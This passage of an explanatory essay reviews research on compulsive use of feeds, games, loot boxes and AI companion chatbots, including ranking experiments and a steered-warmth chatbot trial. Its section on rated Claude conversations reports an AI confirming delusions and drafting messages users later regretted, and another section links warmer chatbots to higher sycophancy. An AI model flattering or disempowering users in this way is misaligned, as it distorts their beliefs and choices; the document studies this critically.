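The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it can foresee what will happen. With p at 0.95, it will open the app only if the first video is worth at least 20 times the time it takes to watch. As a company makes its content more moreish, sessions therefore get longer until the user abruptly quits. If only moreishness changes, the most engaging feed leaves the user with no net benefit. Becker and Murphy's theory also predicts sudden quitting, so it can't show which account of the user's welfare is right. A link shared by a friend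 can start a session before the reflective self has decided whether to open the app, and a message from Mira's companion might do the same.

Swapping p and q in the formula for length doesn't change the answer. The table compares two invented feeds. On both, a video is worth 6 to the reflective self while that self is interested, and the time the video takes is worth 1.

| | Reflective interest (q) | Moreishness (p) | Expected session | Net value |
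|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 videos | 49 |
| Feed B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 videos | 1 |

The two feeds have the same pattern of short and long sessions, as well as the same average. An engineer who sees only how long people stay can't tell that A is worth far more to its users than B. Mira's assistant would have the same problem if it had only a log of her use. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in designed to help a person by re-ranking their feed would also have to favour whatever is most engaging if it had only their activity to go on.

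The model doesn't imply that long sessions are bad. Better videos can lengthen a session by keeping the reflective self interested. Some changes make content both more valuable and more moreish, so users benefit up to a point, after which further changes make them worse off. Sessions can also grow for reasons unrelated to impulse. For example, someone may have to watch a long series of instructional videos because no shorter one exists.

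Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that could separate the selves:

- A platform can ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. In the model the gap is p/(1 − p), which is 1 video on feed A and 9 on feed B. Researchers have tried to estimate such unwanted use in the field.
- It can survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.
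- It can insert a break. People who are still interested will mostly carry on, while those who were staying on impulse will often leave. Autoplay works the other way, so if it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.
- It can count how many people come back. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, users are probably getting less from it.

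An assistant could try some of this on a small scale. For instance, it could ask Mira on Sunday how long she would like to spend on the feed that week, then show her the actual total the following Sunday. The gap between the two figures would be large for the unwilling Mira and small for the willing one.

It would also find a small gap for the converted Mira, because she now says that she wants the four hours. A gap can close because people cut their use to the amount they want or because they come to want the amount they use, and a single week's answers would look the same in both cases. The model can't help with her case, because it assumes that users don't change. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. That is reasonable when people regret how they spent their evenings, but it doesn't settle what to do when the reflective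 preferences themselves have changed.

### Conversations that users rated highly

Ratings might seem a better guide than time spent, since they record what people think of an experience. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who's in Charge?*, using conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for disempowerment, which they define as a user coming to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values.

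Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the person. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, used one AI model to screen out irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, and had a stronger model grade the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

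Severe cases were rare. Claude confirmed a delusion or otherwise risked seriously distorting someone's beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. It risked seriously distorting value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 and actions in about 1 in 6,000. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some such distortion, against less than 1% for software development. Users mostly asked Claude for the responses they got, such as a judgement on whether a partner was manipulative or the wording of a message to send, and they seldom pushed back.

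To find out how people felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average for beliefs, value judgements and actions alike. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't truly theirs. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then written things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

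The data only partly support the conclusion that people approve at first and regret it later. The researchers often identified actual harm by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret can be expected to give poor ratings. The study also compared different conversations rather than following the same people over time. Users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. The ratings do show that users don't reliably mark down conversations that put their judgement at risk, which is a problem for any company that trains its models on user approval.

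Training a model on broader standards may not solve that problem. The researchers had one version of Claude write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. They sampled 32 replies to each from another version, and a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as replies chosen without it.

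People who had taken on a distorted belief, and in some cases acted on it, were the exception to the drop in ratings and gave more thumbs-up than average. Most of them kept believing it even when they had lost money or damaged a relationship, so a company reading their ratings would have counted them as satisfied users.

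## How much use of feeds and games do users regret?

If Mira plans on Sunday to watch an hour of videos a night and then watches four, her overuse is three hours a night. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured this kind of overuse in about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. They averaged a combined 153 minutes a day on the six apps studied: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and the phone's web browser. The results therefore include ordinary web browsing, although they are usually quoted as figures for social media.

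The economists define digital addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app today increases a person's demand for it later. A self-control problem means that people use more today than they would have chosen beforehand.

### Bonuses and limits

To test for habit formation, Allcott and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Unlike the gull chick example, this is evidence that exposure strengthens the want in people, but it doesn't show which part of the apps is responsible. Habit formation isn't always bad, since practising the piano may also make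 someone want to play more.

The group learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. In Becker and Murphy's theory, people who know that an app is habit-forming should start cutting down early, because that makes it easier to use the app less during the paid weeks. Participants seem to have understood the habit, since they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. But they cut only about 5 minutes a day in advance, roughly 12% of what the economists' model predicts for people who take the habit fully into account.

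A second experiment tested the same people's self-control. A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When they reached a limit, the phone closed the app. Some could extend the limit at once, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. The survey encouraged them to set limits, but nobody paid them to. Of the group, 89% set at least one limit that was tighter than their usual use, and more than three weeks after the last survey, 78% still had one. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This fits Elster's objection to rational addiction, which was that a consistent planner would have no use for a way to restrict themselves.

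The 22 minutes don't include the further use that results when overuse builds a habit. The economists fitted a model to both experiments and estimated that without self-control problems, people would eventually use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction. A simplified calculation shows how 22 minutes can grow to 48. If each extra minute of regular use eventually leads to m more minutes, the total is 22 × (1 + m + m² + …), or 22/(1 − m), which equals 48 when m is about 0.54.

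The 31% estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. It also assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. That assumption probably makes the estimate too low, since many people could extend their limits. But the estimate may be too high because participants chose to join the study and the survey walked them through setting limits that matched the use they had called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had less effect. When they reweighted the sample to resemble American adults, the estimate rose.

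Limits may also need to suit the person. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of interruption on 104 users of short-video apps during a week of ordinary scrolling: a pop-up, a visual disturbance that gradually grew stronger, and a haptic disturbance that did the same. People's responses depended on how well they usually regulate their own behaviour.

### Few heavy overusers, many light ones

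Participants differed widely around the 48-minute average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Asked about their phone use as a whole, 42% of people said it was about right and almost nobody said it was too little. Those who thought it was too much wanted to cut it by 34% on average.

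The experiment measures use against the choices people make in advance, so it can't detect a want like the converted Mira's, and neither could asking her each Sunday. If such wants are common, 31% underestimates how much use the apps have produced by changing people. It is still a reasonable estimate of how much use people like the unwilling Mira would like to be rid of.

Survey scales of addiction can give a more alarming impression. In the same experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one sign of severe addiction. But the moderate signs include checking the phone immediately on waking, which more than 70% did. The scales do track behaviour to some extent. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' survey answers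 with viewing records they had donated, and found that the more addicted group watched for longer. But watching for longer isn't a disorder, and the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, has no diagnosis for social media addiction, although it recognises gambling as a behavioural addiction.

Sceptics also doubt that heavy use causes much of the distress that accompanies it, since unhappy people may turn to their phones for comfort. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier social media use or gaming increased symptoms of anxiety or depression. Experiments on adults avoid this problem by changing use at random, and the measured effects are small. The bonus improved Allcott and colleagues' index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Happiness,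 life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The brief also cites a later study in which people who gave up Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks gained about 0.05 standard deviations on a similar index.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. So people can be better off with an app than without it and still use it too much. For most users, the regretted time seems more like a mild waste than a real harm, but an average doesn't rule out serious harm to the 13% who lose more than 100 minutes a day.

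### Games and the diagnosis of gaming disorder

Games were among the nine kinds of app that participants in Allcott and colleagues' study most wanted to cut back on. Unlike social media use, gaming has its own medical diagnosis. The World Health Organization included gaming disorder in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), which took effect in 2022. A person with the disorder has poor control over when and how much they play, puts games ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing or plays more despite the harm. The pattern must also seriously impair their family life, social life, education or work, normally for at least 12 months.

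Long hours alone don't meet this definition. If Mira spent her four hours on a game but kept her job and friends, she wouldn't qualify, even if she regretted every evening. Someone who had lost a job through gaming might qualify while insisting that nothing was wrong. So although regret and disorder overlap, one can't be used as a measure of the other.

Estimates of how many people have gaming disorder range from less than 1% to more than 10%. *Internet Gaming Disorder* (Andrew Przybylski, Netta Weinstein and Kou Murayama, 2017) surveyed nearly 19,000 people in several countries, using criteria that American psychiatrists had proposed. It estimated that between 0.3% and 1% of the general population might qualify for a diagnosis. More than two-thirds of players reported no symptoms. *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Matthew Stevens and colleagues, 2021) combined 53 studies and estimated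 3.05%. When it included only the studies with stricter sampling, the estimate fell to 1.96%, with a margin of error from 0.2% to 17%.

Stevens and colleagues found that the choice of screening questionnaire explained 77% of the variation between studies. Some include a question about whether the person thinks about games a lot, and an enthusiast would also answer yes. Few can establish that gaming has damaged someone's life. Recruiting participants through gaming forums also raises the estimates.

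Even a fairly accurate questionnaire will overestimate how common a rare disorder is. Suppose that 1% of players have gaming disorder, and a questionnaire detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. It will flag 0.9% of players correctly and nearly 3% by mistake, so the survey will report a rate of almost 4%, and about three-quarters of the people it counts won't have the disorder. An interview with a clinician could identify the people flagged by mistake, but large surveys rarely include one.

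### Loot boxes and playtime limits

Some games sell loot boxes, packages of virtual items whose contents players discover only after paying. The uncertain reward resembles a slot machine's. In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, David Zendle and Paul Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those with more severe gambling problems tended to spend more on loot boxes. The link was weaker for other purchases in games, so a general tendency to spend freely doesn't fully explain it. Shaun Stephen Garea and colleagues (2021) combined the available studies and found a correlation of about 0.26, which means that about 7% of the variation in loot box spending (0.26 squared) is associated with problem gambling.

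This correlation could arise because loot boxes lead people into gambling or because they attract people who already have gambling problems. Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark (2023), in *The gamblers of the future?*, followed young adults who did not yet gamble and found that those who spent money on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later. That fits the first explanation, although some people may have a taste for risk that leads them to loot boxes first and gambling later. In either case, the company earns a disproportionate amount from customers who have trouble stopping, and a model that learns from spending will learn most from them.

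In 2019 China legally restricted players under 18 to 90 minutes of play on most days. Zendle, Catherine Flick and colleagues (2023) examined the effect in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, using records of more than 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion Chinese gamer profiles. Heavy play did not fall after the rules took effect, and an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to be played heavily in any given week.

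The records didn't include players' ages, so a rise among adults could hide a drop among children. Children may also have borrowed adults' accounts, and the study doesn't cover the much stricter limits China introduced in 2021. Still, the contrast with Allcott and colleagues' participants is suggestive, because those participants chose their own limits and most kept them for months when they could have removed them.

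None of these studies compares a game tuned by machine learning with one that isn't, and people can design loot boxes without AI, so the studies provide little evidence about what AI adds. For feeds, researchers have been able to make that kind of comparison by switching off the AI ranking.

### Using an app and wishing it away

Some people would like a platform to disappear but still have good reason to use it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied this with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The researchers used real money to measure how much students would need to be paid to give up an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked how students would value having everyone, themselves included, deactivate together.

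In the 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, students wanted an average of $59 to quit TikTok while others stayed on it, and $47 to quit Instagram. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone quit TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. A student who quits alone misses what friends are sharing, and the app seems valuable partly because it prevents that loss. In the published version, the platforms likewise have positive value by the usual measure, but negative value once the researchers count the harm to people who don't use them.

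A time limit can help with a self-control problem, where a person's later behaviour departs from their plans, but these students may have been following their plans exactly. An assistant that closed Mira's account because she wished the app didn't exist could leave her worse off, since her friends would still be using it. This applies mainly to apps where people follow one another, because Mira wouldn't be left out of anything if she missed a night of strangers' videos.

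### What a ranked feed picks out

If a feed's ranking served users' considered wishes, users should say they want the posts it chooses. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

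People rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political ones. Ranked tweets also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking keeps people on the site longer, so ranking was evidently better at holding attention than at finding what people said they wanted.

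Milli and colleagues then reordered the tweets by people's answers. The new feeds were less angry and hostile, but mostly because they dropped tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So people can state preferences that they would reject on reflection. But the study had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a larger supply might have produced a better mixture.

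Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a later comparison that used values instead of ratings. Researchers surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They found that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into that user's recommended feed than posts in line with them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with what they disagree with, and to the ranking counting an angry reply as interest. But some people enjoy an argument, so a post that clashes with someone's values isn't necessarily one they would rather not have seen.

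Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which, unlike in the previous two studies, the researchers controlled the ranking. A team led by William Brady ran it on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Over eight weeks around the 2024 American election, 2,000 users each received a feed ranked for engagement, a chronological feed, or one that gave less room to extreme and very frequent posters. The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. But people on the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky less than people on the feed that limited extreme posters.

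Personalisation can add enjoyment as well. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week on their normal feed and then a week on one less tailored to their interests. In the second week they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and felt more in control, but enjoyed it less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so keeping a daily record of their use might have caused some of the change. If the result is right, ranking leads people both to videos they are glad to have seen and to time they regret spending, and removing it reduces both.

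### How much of the time comes from ranking?

Several platforms have replaced ranked feeds with simpler ones for some users. *Bonsai* (2025) collects results from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, in which an Indian app similar to TikTok showed 2 million users randomly selected posts for a month and left the ranking on for 6 million others.

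| Platform | Feed that replaced the ranked one | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Chronological | 38% fewer impressions a day |
| Facebook | Partly chronological | 20% less time |
| Instagram | Partly chronological | 10% less time |
| Indian video app | Random | 35% less time, 14% fewer posts viewed |

On these figures, ranking accounts for between a tenth and a little over a third of the use of a platform. Without ranking, people still have the endless supply of short videos, the notifications and their friends. The Indian result is probably near the upper end of what ranking can add, because a random feed is worse than one a human editor would put together. Time on that app fell much more than the number of posts, so people must have spent roughly a quarter less time on each post. Ranking there seems to work largely by finding videos that people will watch for longer.

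The figures could overstate ranking's effect on the total time people spend on apps, because the users in Kalra's survey whose feeds had changed most reported spending more time on other apps. Kalra focused on posts attacking India's Muslim minority, and found that users who saw fewer of them on the random feed shared a larger proportion of those they did see. A 1% fall in exposure reduced sharing by an estimated 0.16%. Users' taste for these posts seems to have predated the ranking, and a month without ranking did little to change it.

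Switching a ranking off may also reveal too little of its effect. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, and 4,965 completed the study. Switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among people who had been using the chronological one, but switching the ranking off made no significant difference to engagement among people who had been using it. Neither change affected well-being.

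Gauthier and colleagues attribute a similar asymmetry in political attitudes to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was switched off. So past ranking still partly determines what long-standing users see in a chronological feed. Ranking may also have influenced what creators post, since they have had years to learn what it promotes. Switching ranking off for one person in an experiment doesn't reverse these effects.

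The medium's effect is harder to isolate. *Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse* compares Americans who took up TikTok with others who took up Instagram or Facebook before those apps had short videos. Among 1,764 people, short video raised total phone use by up to 17%. But TikTok also had its own ranking algorithm, so the comparison can't separate the algorithm's effect from the format's. *The Cost of Captured Attention* describes an experiment in which people used an app for nearly ten minutes a day when it had features designed to keep them on it, and for less than five when it didn't. People who could adjust those features or turn them off used it for about six minutes a day.

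Allcott and colleagues' 31% is the share of use that people would have avoided if they had kept to their plans. The 35% from India is the share that disappeared when posts became random, including videos that people were happy to watch. Together, the figures don't show that ranking causes the overuse. An experiment could test this by letting people set their own limits on ranked and unranked feeds. If ranking causes overuse, people with ranked feeds should set tighter limits relative to their normal use and be willing to pay more for those limits.

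A field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, comes closest to testing whether ranking strengthens the want. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some participants to turn off personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Afterwards, the people who had turned off personalisation used Douyin less than the control group and thought less well of it. Those who had stopped went back to using it about as much as before, and their mental health was worse. Watching duller videos for a month apparently weakened the want more than watching none, perhaps because people who keep opening an app that no longer rewards them learn to expect less from it. If so, turning off personalisation might help the unwilling Mira for longer than locking her out of the app.

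## What do companion apps do to their users' wants?

Outside researchers can build their own version of a chatbot and change one trait at a time, whereas with a feed they can usually do little more than switch the company's ranking on or off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's friendliness this way. Their two trials offer fairly direct evidence on whether an AI companion makes people want AI companionship more.

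### Five versions of one chatbot

The researchers started with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. They collected pairs of replies to the same message. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing simulated emotion or claiming personal experiences, while the other was formal and distant. From these pairs they trained a steering vector v, a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations and the second kind more likely when subtracted. If h stands for the activations at one layer of the model, the steered chatbot uses:

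h + λv

The number λ sets how strongly the model is steered. The researchers used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which gave five versions from cold to very warm, with the ordinary model at 0. They steered the model instead of instructing it to be warm because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, chatbots that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

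In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or government policy, with a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Of these, 1,820 stayed to the last day. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

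The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the main trial. Every rating is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Seeking minus avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Saw the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
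| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot, so the chatbot's manner caused these differences. But the differences are modest, and on average people saw even the warm versions as more of a tool than a friend.

### Liking it less and missing it more

In the first session, people found the seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues emphasise that people got used to the warmth of the seeking versions, but this explains only about half of the change. Ratings of the seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the 19 sessions after the first, while ratings of the avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or between 3 and 4 points in total.

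A company that tests a new version briefly will therefore overestimate how much people will keep enjoying its warmth. Meta's week-long tests would have ended well before the gap closed, and a rating of a single reply captures even less of the change.

Every Friday, participants also rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which the researchers call separation distress. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all five versions, and slightly faster for the warmer ones. People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster for the warmer versions. The researchers interpret this as users wanting the conversations more without liking them more, as can happen in drug addiction.

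The comparison with addiction is loose. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose a paid daily activity that 93% said they had enjoyed. Sadness also rose among people who spent the month debating policy with a cold chatbot. Random assignment shows that warmth made people sadder to stop, but not how much of the general rise came from attachment rather than regret that the study was ending.

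To avoid relying only on self-reports, the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Staying took unpaid time, but 44% stayed. They had reported far more separation distress than those who left. The odds of staying were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But people with warm chatbots weren't significantly more likely to stay than people with cold ones, partly because many people also stayed to say goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who said goodbye to that version, 16% felt more negative about it afterward, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions.

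The last row of the table is the most relevant to amplified preferences. After adjustment for their initial answers, people with a warm chatbot rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised this rating by 7.5 points. In the single-session trial, neither warmth nor personal discussion made a significant difference a month later. Repetition therefore seems to matter, as expected if exposure strengthens the want.

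The 5.8 points could partly reflect cold chatbots putting people off. People who had a month of conversations ended up more interested in AI companionship than those who had one session, which suggests a real increase, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. They also didn't track whether anyone went on to use a companion app. A third of participants said they had already turned to AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly to general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

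The researchers also looked at each person's trend over the month. For 45%, liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting rose together, and for 18% both fell. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without becoming sadder at parting. The remaining 23% became sadder at parting while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this last group. When warm chatbots and personal topics were compared with cold chatbots and policy topics, it was one more person for every 11. But the main classification used only the direction of each trend, so it would include people whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly, many of whom would be far from compulsive use.

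### The most attractive dose

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest at a warmth of about λ = 0.5, and lower at λ = 1. The researchers compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The result also resembles the experiment with altered pictures, in which stronger exaggeration had less effect. Neither result fits a simple theory of superstimuli, in which a stronger signal always draws a stronger response.

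Given the curve, a company that tunes a chatbot to keep people talking may end up with one that is only moderately warm, and a reviewer looking for extreme behaviour could easily pass it. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model rate 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to zero.

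As the researchers raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5, the chatbot became warmer, and its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. The trial used a narrower range, but the warmer versions probably also agreed with people more, so part of what people missed may have been the agreement.

Giving the chatbot a memory, on the other hand, made little difference to how much people liked it or how attached they became. They noticed the memory, rating the chatbot's recall at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without. But a warm chatbot with no memory still seemed considerably more personal than a cold one. This is some evidence against the idea that tailoring makes companions hard to leave, though the memory consisted only of summaries of a few short conversations. Tailoring might have more effect when a companion can draw on months of Mira's confidences and its company retrains it on her replies.

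### Brief comfort and small effects on well-being

People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, and the benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the warm versions had no discernible effect on either measure of psychosocial health. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (margin of error −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10), which covers loneliness and contact with others. These margins make a large benefit or harm unlikely at this level of use.

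People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations may not have hurt anyone, since the personal group was no different from people who had only one session, while the policy group was better off than them. If that comparison is sound, the personal conversations took the place of something more useful, but it is again a comparison between two trials.

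Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes total at most three hours and twenty minutes, less than Mira spends on her phone in one evening. She therefore can't conclude from the trial that heavy use is harmless. She also can't conclude that her want would keep growing with more use, because the effect might level off.

Other experiments have also found that short periods of use change little. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health, although a study of that size could easily miss a small one.

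*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by MIT and OpenAI, which followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to different conditions, and their revised analysis found no significant effects of those conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, and someone having a bad month may talk to it more.

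Some short-term experiments do find a benefit. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which companions reduced loneliness. *Can AI make us less lonely?*, an article in To Vima by researchers in the field, argues for keeping an open mind about anything that helps. It also notes that some apps focus on being exciting without making users feel heard, and may do little for loneliness. A conversation can bring relief without leaving someone less lonely a month later, though the relief may still be worth having.

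### Are companion users lonelier because of the app?

Surveys of existing companion app users cover much heavier and longer use than the trials, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in their results. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 people who donated conversations, 93% had at least one that the researchers classed as companionship.

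People who used the chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being than people who used them for other reasons, whichever of three methods the researchers used to identify companionship use. Heavier use in general, however, went with higher well-being. Confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being, but the link for chatbots depended on the main reason for use. Among people who came mainly for other reasons, those who shared more about themselves had slightly higher well-being (a slope of 0.08). Among those who came mainly for companionship, those who shared more had lower well-being (a slope of −0.30).

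That contrast is uncertain, because it wasn't statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their relationships instead of their stated main reason. Among people who came mainly for companionship, the link between heavy use and higher well-being disappeared but didn't reverse, since their slope was 0.30 − 0.31, or about zero.

According to Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), people with few friends felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. But the study surveyed everyone only once, so it can't show that they became lonelier. It also found no sign that using chatbots for companionship was more strongly linked to lower well-being among people with small social networks than among people with large ones. Heavy use was more strongly linked to higher well-being among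 people with fewer close friends and relatives, which is the opposite of what the headline suggests. People with small networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but they may have been lonely before they started.

Following people over time can help establish which came first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start still did at follow-up, and they also confided in them more and used them more for companionship. People whose main reason at the start was companionship later used chatbots more intensively, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier intensity of use.

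The researchers interpret this as chatbot use leading to more use. That may be right, but people who enjoy chatbots more than others would also be heavy users in both surveys. A quarter of the people who took the second survey had stopped using chatbots. The study also lost 63% of its participants, largely because they had left the recruitment platform.

People who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers multiplied these two associations to estimate how much of the link between chatbot use and well-being is explained by time with others. For intensity of use, the result is about −0.17 × 0.14, or −0.02. If chatbot use lowers well-being by reducing time with others, a person whose use is one standard deviation above average would lose about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being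 this way. This explanation may be wrong, because the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, at the same time as well-being. Unhappy people may instead withdraw from their friends and then turn to a chatbot.

Loneliness and chatbot use may also feed each other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* covers a study in which lonely people turned to chatbots for companionship and may have become lonelier over time. The researchers warned against strong conclusions because the analysis was exploratory and one version of it didn't find the increase in loneliness. A meta-analysis of 21 papers, cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, also found links in both directions. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study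 that used social media data to approximate an experiment. Talayeh Aledavood, who worked on the study, stresses that the effects depend heavily on context.

### Two weeks without AI

Experiments that take AI away from existing users avoid some of these problems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block more than 30 services.

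Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went two weeks without AI. That group also met more people in person and felt better supported, and it didn't spend significantly more or less time working. Two weeks after the longer break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly. The effect on loneliness is about as small as the effects on well-being in the experiments that paid people to cut down on social media.

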